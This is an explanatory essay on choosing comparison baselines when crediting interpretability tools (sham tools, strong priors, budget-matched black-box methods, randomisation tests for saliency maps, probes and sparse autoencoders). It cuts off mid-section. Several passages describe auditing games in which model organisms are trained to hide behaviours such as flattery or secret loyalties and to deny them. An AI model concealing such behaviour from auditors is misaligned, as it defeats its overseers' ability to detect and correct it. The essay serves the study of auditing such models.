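# Choosing the baseline when crediting interpretability methods with insight

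## What a claim of insight compares

Interpretability research tries to find out why an AI model behaves as it does, usually by examining what happens inside it. This is needed because developers design a training process, which then produces a neural network whose workings nobody wrote down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for understanding such a network: knowledge of its mechanisms should let a person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

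Some interpretability methods offer an account of why a model acted as it did, and they fail if that account is wrong. Others offer only leads for an auditor, meaning a person or an AI agent who checks a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. A wrong lead wastes only a little time, provided somebody checks it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes reading one tool's output for recurring themes and then trying to corroborate them by independent means, because single statements in the output can be false.

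People who try an interpretability method tend to report that "the tool helped". That report is incomplete unless they also say what they compared the tool with.

### The tools and the tests

A neural network stores what it learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it turns a particular input into an output. White-box tools use weights or activations, while black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who use white-box tools hope that the internals hold privileged information, meaning facts about a model that its inputs and outputs do not reveal.

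Saliency maps, among the older white-box methods, highlight the parts of an input (typically the pixels of an image) that mattered for the model's prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version, the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's score for a class.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. They must choose the property in advance and supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. People or language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the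 text that activates it.

Newer tools, such as activation oracles, produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Activation Oracles* with a model that plays the game Taboo. The model hints at the secret word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle names the word from the model's activations.

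A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) can describe an activation without being given a question about it. One model turns the activation into text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the pair recovers about 60 to 80 per cent of the activation for several Claude models. This score measures how closely the vectors match, so a high score does not make the description true. In an example from Anthropic, an NLA attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

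These tools are hard to score because usually nobody knows the real reason for a model's behaviour. Researchers therefore train models, called model organisms, to have a known behaviour, and test whether people or agents can find it in an auditing game. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms around 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to disclose those behaviours. Their auditing agent makes ten guesses at the end of each investigation and wins if any of them matches the hidden behaviour.

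### Compared with what

Medicine has long dealt with this question. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, says control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate the effects of the treatment from those of other factors, such as the natural course of the disease or the expectations of patients and observers. The guidance describes several kinds of control and says that none is adequate in every situation and that a trial can often use more than one.

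An auditor who finds a hidden behaviour while using a tool might have found it without the tool. The auditor might also have worked harder because the tool looked impressive, or noticed the behaviour in the conversation rather than in the tool's output. Each comparison condition rules out only one or two of these explanations, so uplift is performance with the tool minus performance in a *stated* comparison condition.

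Anthropic's own auditing game shows why the baseline should be stated. Auditors with NLAs found a planted motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, against less than 3 per cent for auditors without them, who could still have other interpretability tools. The comparison is useful for judging whether NLAs add something to those other tools, but it doesn't show whether a skilled questioner with no internal access would have done as well.

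### The comparison conditions

The simplest baseline is the no-tool baseline, in which the same person or agent does the same task without the interpretability tool. Comparing against it rules out the possibility that the auditor would have succeeded anyway. The auditor usually still has other tools, though. For example, the default agent in Sheshadri et al. can write system prompts for the target model and hold long conversations with it.

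A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but carries no relevant information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, wrote some for a diet app, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," which doesn't explain why the algorithm needs them. If people respond to this as they do to a real explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

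The equivalent in an audit is a sham tool, whose output looks real but comes from the wrong model, input or feature. A random explanation, such as a few randomly chosen SAE labels, serves much the same purpose. Sham conditions control for the auditor's expectations and extra effort. They also control for lucky guesses, since any list of odd topics gives an auditor ideas to try, and some will be right by chance.

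A simple heuristic is a rule too basic to count as interpretability. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule and tested how well various methods predict new decisions. One of their heuristics copies the answer from the most similar case already seen. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which follows the same protocol, uses such baselines as a floor because the rule is sometimes obvious from the observed answers. For saliency maps, the heuristic is an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without a model or any training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some of the maps. A tool that cannot beat the heuristic may be succeeding only because the task is easy.

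In the transcript-only baseline, the auditor reads only the model's inputs and outputs. Beating this baseline rules out the possibility that a tool merely rewords the transcript, which is a real concern for tools that write prose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which the transcript alone was enough to solve the existing benchmarks for such tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore score activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs by what each adds for an agent that already has the transcript.

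The strong-prior baseline consists of hypotheses formed from general knowledge and a description of the behaviour, before anyone sees the tool's output. If told only that a chatbot praises bad poems, most people in the field would guess that its training rewarded pleasing answers. A tool whose output then points to the same explanation has added little. Language models are also good at this sort of guessing. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024), models that proposed hypotheses without seeing any labelled examples did nearly as well across five datasets as models that saw them, and sometimes better. The baseline matters most when auditors get many guesses, because someone who knows what researchers like to plant in model organisms might win some auditing games within ten tries without using a tool.

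Looking inside a model also uses queries, computation and time, which an auditor could use in other ways. The budget-matched baseline gives the same budget to the best method without internal access. It guards against what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder, a gain that seems to come from looking inside a model but that questioning the model would also have produced. In their benchmark, every method starts from the same ten examples of a model's decisions. One black-box method also questions the model in a very simple way, by starting its answer with the decision and "because" and letting the model finish. The budget-matched comparison is probably the hardest to run fairly, since somebody has to pick the best black-box method and put real work into it.

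The randomised control differs in testing the method before any auditor is involved. Researchers apply the same interpretability method to a randomised network or randomised features, where there is nothing learned to find. Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained copy of the same design and from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the map barely changes, it was not showing what the model had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends the randomised network as a routine check but calls it a low bar. A method can pass this check because its output depends on the trained weights, yet still give an auditor nothing useful.

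### An invented example

In a made-up example, four groups of 100 auditors look for a behaviour planted in the same model. Thirty auditors succeed with only ordinary chat access, 38 with a sham tool, 45 with the interpretability tool, and 50 with a good black-box method on the same budget.

| Comparison condition | Successes out of 100 | Uplift of the tool (45 successes) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
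| Nothing | 30 | +15 points | +2 to +28 |
| Sham tool | 38 | +7 points | −7 to +21 |
| Good black-box method | 50 | −5 points | −19 to +9 |

All three uplifts are correct, but a reader who sees only one will judge the tool differently from a reader who sees only another. If the figures are taken at face value, 8 of the 15 points in the top row come from having something that looks like tool output, whatever it contains. Someone choosing a single method for next month's audit would pick the black-box method.

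With 100 auditors per group, only the +15 difference has a range clearly above zero. Detecting a true difference between 38 and 45 per cent four times out of five would take roughly 770 auditors per group, which is feasible with AI agents but rarely with people.

The −5 also doesn't make the tool worthless, because the two methods may catch different cases. Testing this requires two more groups of auditors, one with the black-box method and the tool, and one with the black-box method and a sham. Drug researchers call this an add-on study. The black-box group also helps establish what FDA calls assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective one. If all four groups had scored 30, the tool might have been useless, or the game might have been too hard for anything to help. The difference between 50 and 30 is evidence that better methods do find more.

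### Trust, correct prediction and new hypotheses

In the example, success meant finding a planted behaviour. Studies of explanation also count other outcomes as help. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) lists user trust, task performance and the user's mental model of the system as separate measures. For an auditing tool, the useful distinction is between trust, correct prediction and a new true hypothesis.

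Worthless output can raise a reader's trust. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them when no such system existed. In one experiment, this made people think they had done better but had no significant effect on their errors. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers and found that written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks. An auditor's remark that a tool was illuminating is therefore evidence that the auditor trusts it, but little evidence of anything else.

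Prediction is easier to check. Counterfactual simulatability tests an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model does on altered inputs. Karvonen and colleagues give an example in their study of naturally occurring behaviours. Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. One explanation is that the parameter names misled the model. If so, the error should go away with neutral names. When the parameters were named "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. A tool deserves credit here if people or agents who have its output predict such results better than those who have only the transcript, even if the output tells them nothing they would call a discovery.

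A new true hypothesis is the hardest result to credit, because it has to be shown to be both new and true. Experiments settle whether it is true, but judging whether it is new requires the strong-prior baseline, so someone has to write down the obvious guesses before the tool runs. In another case from the same study, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, which is the kind of cause such a list might well miss. When the investigating agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story stayed a comedy.

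Tools can also help with hypotheses that were already on the list. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, labelled examples did little to help propose hypotheses but helped in choosing among them. An interpretability tool might similarly move the right guess from seventh place to first. That would save an auditor a good deal of time, but a study that counts only new hypotheses would give the tool no credit.

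## Theory: how much a tool can add to what the auditor already knows

If an auditor made perfect use of everything learned from questioning a model, a tool could improve the auditor's predictions only by providing new information. Zhong and colleagues express this idea as an inequality that bounds how much a tool's output can improve the accuracy of those predictions.

### The bound and its proof

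The inequality has five ingredients:

- D is the transcript, meaning the queries and the model's answers that the auditor has seen.
- V is the explanation that the model gives when the auditor asks for one.
- W is the output of the interpretability tool.
- X is a new input.
- Y is the model's answer to X, which is either yes or no.

Let A(D, V) be the highest accuracy that any method could reach in predicting Y from D, V and X. Let A(D, V, W) be the highest accuracy when the method can use W as well. Then

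0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) is how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Settling a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely takes 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the right-hand inequality, suppose someone with D, V and X gives "yes" a probability of p, and seeing W changes this to q. The best guess is the more likely answer, so the chance of being right is ½ + |p − ½| before seeing W and ½ + |q − ½| after. These differ by at most |q − p|.

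For a yes-or-no question, |q − p| is the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average of that divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information. Since an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, the average distance is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information.

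### How little information a gain needs

If a tool's output carries 0.005 nats of new information, the tool can add at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Conversely, a gain of g requires at least 2g² nats, which is 0.0002 nats for one percentage point, 0.02 for ten and 0.08 for twenty.

These amounts are small. The 0.005 nats that allow a five-point gain are about 0.7 per cent of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A tool could produce that gain and still reveal almost nothing about how the model decides.

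A tool can also provide information without improving the auditor's accuracy. Suppose an auditor thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 60 per cent half the time and to 40 per cent the other half. The output carries about 0.020 nats and raises accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent, which is almost exactly the maximum gain for that much information. If the auditor instead starts at 60 per cent and the output moves this to 70 or 50 with equal probability, it carries slightly more information, 0.021 nats. But accuracy stays at 60 per cent, because "yes" remains at least as good a guess as "no" in both cases. A study could detect this contribution by asking auditors for probabilities, but not by counting only correct answers.

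### Why the baseline is part of the formula

The value of W depends on what is in D and V. If V is a true and complete statement of the model's rule, a tool that reads the same rule perfectly from the activations adds nothing, but a study whose comparison group had only D would still find a large gain from that tool. In formal terms, the elicitation confounder arises when a study measures I(Y; W | D, X) and its readers take the result for I(Y; W | D, V, X). To separate these two quantities, Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely and some to give no explanation.

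A longer transcript can make a tool more valuable. Some of the researchers' models decide whether to buy a car from ten listed facts, using a randomly drawn rule. Suppose a tool correctly reports that only colour and price matter. An auditor who has seen no decisions cannot use this report, because it leaves open which colours and prices lead to "yes". The report could be very useful to an auditor who has seen ten decisions, but one who has seen ten thousand could probably work out the rule without it.

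The formula also compares an auditor who has D, V and W with one who has D and V, so the tool is added to the baseline rather than replacing it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why this matters for probes. Researchers often score a probe on some layer of a network and subtract the score of a probe on a baseline, such as the identity of each word. Suppose a layer encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so the probe on this layer does worse than the probe on word identity. The subtraction then gives a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

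Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and the layer together, and another on the baseline alone. In the language model ELMo, part-of-speech information fell by 0.04 bits from the first contextual layer to the second when measured by simple subtraction, but by only 0.02 bits when measured by the conditional method. An auditing study makes the same mistake as simple subtraction if it compares auditors who have only a tool with auditors who have only a transcript, and treats the difference as what the tool adds.

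Auditors also bring judgement that no transcript contains. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest measuring it by collecting people's decisions without the explanation, then calculating how much an ideal agent who already had those decisions would gain from the explanation. They applied this method to an earlier study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what readers' unaided judgements already contained. Showing the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, a result that a pilot without explanations would have predicted.

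### Where real auditors depart from the bound

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent who has a model's input and prediction gains nothing from an explanation that is a fixed function of the two, because the explanation only reprocesses what the agent already has. In an audit, however, the model itself is unknown. The result still applies to a tool that only rewords the transcript, but a white-box tool can give even an ideal reader of the transcript new information, because two models can give the same answer to the same prompt with different activations.

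Rewording can still help a real auditor, because it saves work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. In classical information theory, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded messages, since someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. Xu and colleagues define usable information by fixing the set of prediction methods an observer can run, then measuring how much better the best prediction is when the observer has the message. By this definition, decoding creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to features that researchers derive from a dataset, which add no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

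A tool that condenses thousands of pages of transcript would really help in the same way. But an ordinary language model might condense the transcript just as well, so assessing this kind of gain requires a budget-matched baseline.

Because tools can save auditors work, it is also hard to infer from measured uplift how much information a tool added. Suppose auditors score 50 per cent without a tool and 60 per cent with it. This gain doesn't establish that the output carried at least 0.02 nats, because the first group may have fallen well short of what their transcript allowed. That conclusion is safe only if auditors with the tool beat the best score anyone could get without it. Nobody can calculate that score for a real model, so the strongest available black-box method has to stand in for it.

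A tool may raise people's accuracy without giving them any information. In another study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their accuracy rose by 10 points with heatmaps that highlighted the words most important to a classifier, and by 7 points (95 per cent range 3 to 10) with heatmaps that highlighted random words. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The real heatmaps raised accuracy by only about 3 points more than the random ones, and the ranges for the two overlap.

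Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem in a small simulated audit, where the auditor left useful information unused. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A larger model, acting as the auditor, then judged which of the two had produced a given text, with or without SAE labels. An ideal agent would have got nearly all the available benefit from three labels. The simulated auditor gained 2 points from three labels and 4 points from five, still far below the ideal. Even those gains are uncertain, because only the prompt with labels described the auditor as a "model security analyst".

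Tools can also make real auditors worse. Xu and colleagues require that a predictor be able to ignore an input, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case, when the predictor would have done better without the input. For people and language models, even the average can be negative, since they may be unable to disregard a vivid but false description. In their study of naturally occurring behaviours, Karvonen and colleagues report that tool outputs informed some of their agent's predictions and misled it on others.

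The bound also treats D as fixed, whereas a real auditor uses leads to decide what to ask next. In the car example, an auditor who has not yet seen any decisions can't predict them from knowing that only colour and price matter, but can use that knowledge to choose which few questions to ask. Zhong and colleagues do not let their agents choose which cases to see, and list this as a limitation. Their set-up could therefore undervalue a tool used mainly to guide questioning.

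### Credit measured against a prior

The baseline should also include what the auditor already believed. A simple way to do this is to score the tool by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raised the auditor's probability for the true hypothesis. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.5 scores 1 bit. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores only about 0.08 bits, because the auditor was already nearly sure, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 scores about 9 bits. A tool that halves the probability scores −1 bit.

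This measure fits the bound well because mutual information is the measure's average, but other measures are also reasonable. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, pointed out that philosophers measure evidential support in several non-equivalent ways, and that many of their arguments depend on which measure they pick. Broessel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, showed that no single measure makes all the important arguments valid.

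The main alternative for an auditor is to divide the probability of the tool's output if the hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that the logarithm of this ratio is the only good candidate if differences between scores are to mean anything. By this measure, raising the hypothesis's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 scores 1.6 bits and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 1.1, so the second step no longer looks negligible. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 scores 3.5 bits, compared with only 0.14 by the first measure.

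The choice of measure should depend on the claim. The first is better for judging a claim that a tool gave someone an insight, because it gives little credit for what they already believed. The second is better for judging a test. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a model may care a great deal about the step from 0.9 to 0.99, even though it reveals nothing they hadn't thought of.

### What ten guesses do to a score

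Many auditing games allow several guesses, which gives prior knowledge more weight. If the hidden behaviour is one of 40 equally likely candidates, an auditor with ten guesses wins 25 per cent of the time without looking at the model.

Real candidates are seldom equally likely, so the best strategy without a tool is to name the ten most likely. If ten popular behaviours account for 60 per cent of those researchers plant, an auditor who knows this wins 60 per cent of the time. In AuditBench, an agent that had the list of 14 hidden behaviours could win about 71 per cent of games by naming any ten. Only a strong-prior baseline can show how close an agent can get to that rate without the list.

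Extra guesses also change how much credit different tools receive. The table shows this for the same 40 equally likely candidates, assuming a tool reliably rules some of them out.

| Candidates left | Information gained | Success with one guess | Success with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no tool) | 0 bits | 2.5% | 25% |
| 20 | 1 bit | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 bits | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.3 bits | 100% | 100% |

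The first bit adds 2.5 points to the score with one guess and 25 points with ten. The second bit brings the ten-guess score to its maximum, so a tool that identifies the behaviour exactly scores no better than one that leaves ten possibilities. Giving the comparison group ten guesses as well removes from the uplift the 25 points that come from guessing alone, but the two tools still score the same. To tell them apart, a study could also report success on the first guess, or ask auditors how probable they think each candidate is.

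### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

Helping an auditor think of a hypothesis and helping the auditor choose between hypotheses call for different baselines.

A tool earns credit for generating a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true and the strong-prior baseline, given as many guesses as the tool's user, misses it or ranks it much lower. Karvonen and colleagues tried such a baseline on four published cases, and language models given only a description usually named the reported cause within three guesses. The researchers expect a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to produce an approximately correct hypothesis for an unexpected behaviour.

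If they are right, a tool can still add a lot. Picking the right hypothesis from ten equally likely ones takes 3.3 bits, and from a hundred it takes 6.6. The strong-prior baseline is no longer enough, because everyone already has the right answer on their list and the transcript may be enough to pick it out. Both groups should get the same candidates and the same transcript, which makes this a transcript-only baseline. Where auditors can query the model, the budget-matched baseline is a harder test, because editing the prompt and sampling 30 new answers may settle a question for which the tool provides only weak evidence.

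The estimate of 10 to 100 guesses is for behaviour that someone has already noticed and can describe. Karvonen and colleagues accept that generating hypotheses is useful in other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual tool outputs or looking for the planted quirk in a model organism. In such work the auditor starts without a description, so the behaviour could be almost anything a model might do. The strong-prior baseline then has to be a list of guesses about models of that kind, written before anyone examines the model being audited. A sham tool is also worth including to control for lucky guesses.

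## Randomisation tests: does the method need a trained model at all?

The randomised control is easy to run because it needs no auditors. If a tool's output is much the same for a trained network and a random one, the output must come from something other than learning, such as the input, the network's design or the analysis itself.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Adebayo and colleagues made this control well known by applying it to saliency maps for image classifiers. They tested the plain gradient and several popular refinements of it, with these results:

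| Method | How it works | What happens when the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much a slight change in each pixel changes the class score | The map changes (pass) |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark relevant regions | The map changes (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures | The map hardly changes (fail) |
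| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map | The map hardly changes (fail) |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value | The outline stays but the signs change (disputed) |
| Integrated gradients | Does much the same with gradients averaged over images that run from blank to real | The outline stays but the signs change (disputed) |

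In the main test, called cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in stages. They started with the top layers and worked down, redrawing the maps as they went, until no learned weights were left after 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact, to see which layers each map depended on. They ran similar tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

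The label test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. The researchers trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95 per cent of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

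Deciding whether two maps are "the same" was the hard part. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels of each map by importance and correlated the rankings, once with the sign of each value and once without it. A negative value marks a pixel that counts against the class. They also used two measures from image processing. One, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch.

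For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on the measure. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird in the attribution map of a photograph, and pixel rankings that ignored the sign of the attributions stayed correlated with the original rankings. When the rankings included signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in an early reply that integrated gradients therefore passes the test if signs are included.

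The outlines remain because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. In a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its importance is zero whatever the gradient is, and the map takes the shape of the digit.

Even without that multiplication, a map can resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a very small network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions gave a positive result. That pattern is constant across a flat region but changes at an edge, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. A viewer who recognises the object may then think its outline explains the network's output.

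### Replies to the saliency tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. The method may be ignoring the network, or both networks may be responding to the same part of the image. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so there is little else for either map to highlight. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

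They therefore built tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed group that included espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. In another, they added a shape to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the shape. Both networks reached 99 per cent accuracy, and each one's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name.

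So guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, does respond to what a network has learned, at least on these tasks. The evidence is mainly a set of example maps, but they are hard to explain any other way. The original failure still matters, because someone looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle still cannot tell whether the network has learned anything.

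*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests, one that randomises the network's weights and one that blurs the image. In the blurring test, the researchers blurred the 30 regions that a map ranked highest, one after another, and measured how fast the network's score for the class fell. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both when the weights are randomised. The paper concedes that blurring has its own weakness, because it gives the network images unlike any in its training data.

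Part of the conflict comes from the similarity measure. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get almost the best possible score for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks do look rather like noise, so the gradient's good result may partly reflect this.

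The other part comes from randomising the layers from the top down. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank in both cases, so the two maps will look somewhat alike. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading.

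This second argument is weaker at the end of the cascade, where guided backpropagation maps had still hardly changed even though no learned weights remained. Binder and colleagues do not reject the idea that an explanation should change when the model changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the test, meant to repair it. One averages results over many slightly altered copies of an image, so that a noisy method gets less credit for its noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes once all the weights are random, instead of comparing two maps.

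Passing even a repaired test proves little about a method. A program could use a network's weights only to seed a random number generator, print the resulting noise as a map, and easily pass the original weight test. Auditors also need to tell a model with a hidden behaviour from a very similar model without it. A tool could easily fail at this even if it can tell a trained network from a random one, which auditors rarely need to do.

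### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be category 7. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label.

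Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A flexible probe that scores highly on parts of speech may do almost as well on the random labels, in which case its high score is weak evidence about the network. A simpler probe with a slightly lower score can be more informative. The control randomises the labels and keeps the network intact, so it measures the probe's capacity to memorise. To measure how much the network's training contributed, researchers also need a random network.

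### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

People usually judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its features have sensible labels, and they have automated this test. A language model gets a feature's label and passages with marked words, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. If it does this well, the feature counts as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

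- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same, but with the trained word vectors kept (a word vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers that stands for a word at the model's input)
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word vector, so that the same word looks different every time it appears

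For the largest model, the three versions with random weights scored about as well as the trained one, while the version with noisy word vectors scored close to chance. This suggests that the interpretable features depend on the same word producing similar activations each time it appears. That still happens in a random network, so an SAE can find a feature for "contract" or "seven" without the network having learned anything about either. With noisy word vectors, the same word has a different vector each time, and such features disappear.

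Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why an SAE works on random networks. Language may already consist of many rare features packed into few dimensions, and multiplying by random weights preserves that structure. Random networks may also make their inputs sparser. Small artificial examples gave some support to both explanations, and the researchers leave open which matters more.

The result has limits. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version. Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also used a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and it revealed a difference that the scores did not show. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract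 things. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words in every layer.

This difference matters more to an auditor than the score does. When a feature fires on one word, the auditor learns that the word is in the text, which the transcript already shows. A list of SAE labels could score well for interpretability even if it consisted largely of labels for such features.

The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its current title makes a narrower claim about the metrics. SAEs may well capture things in trained models that random ones lack, as the paper states, but a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

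### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE's encoder determines which features are active for a given activation. Its decoder holds one direction per feature and adds up the active directions to rebuild the activation. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the whole SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE.

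They began with artificial data, for which the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. In the more realistic version, where some features are common and most are rare, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common.

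The fourth kind, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features for every activation. It recovered 43 per cent of the features in this version and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common, so the data contained enough information to find them. In that easier version, BatchTopK, one of the other kinds, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't imply that an SAE has found the features. The bias towards common features is a particular worry if people use SAEs as audit tools, since a hidden behaviour may show up rarely.

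On real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change during training. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move a little. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 would mean no movement.
- The frozen encoder has random weights that never change, which largely fixes the texts that activate each feature. The activation thresholds and the decoder still learn.

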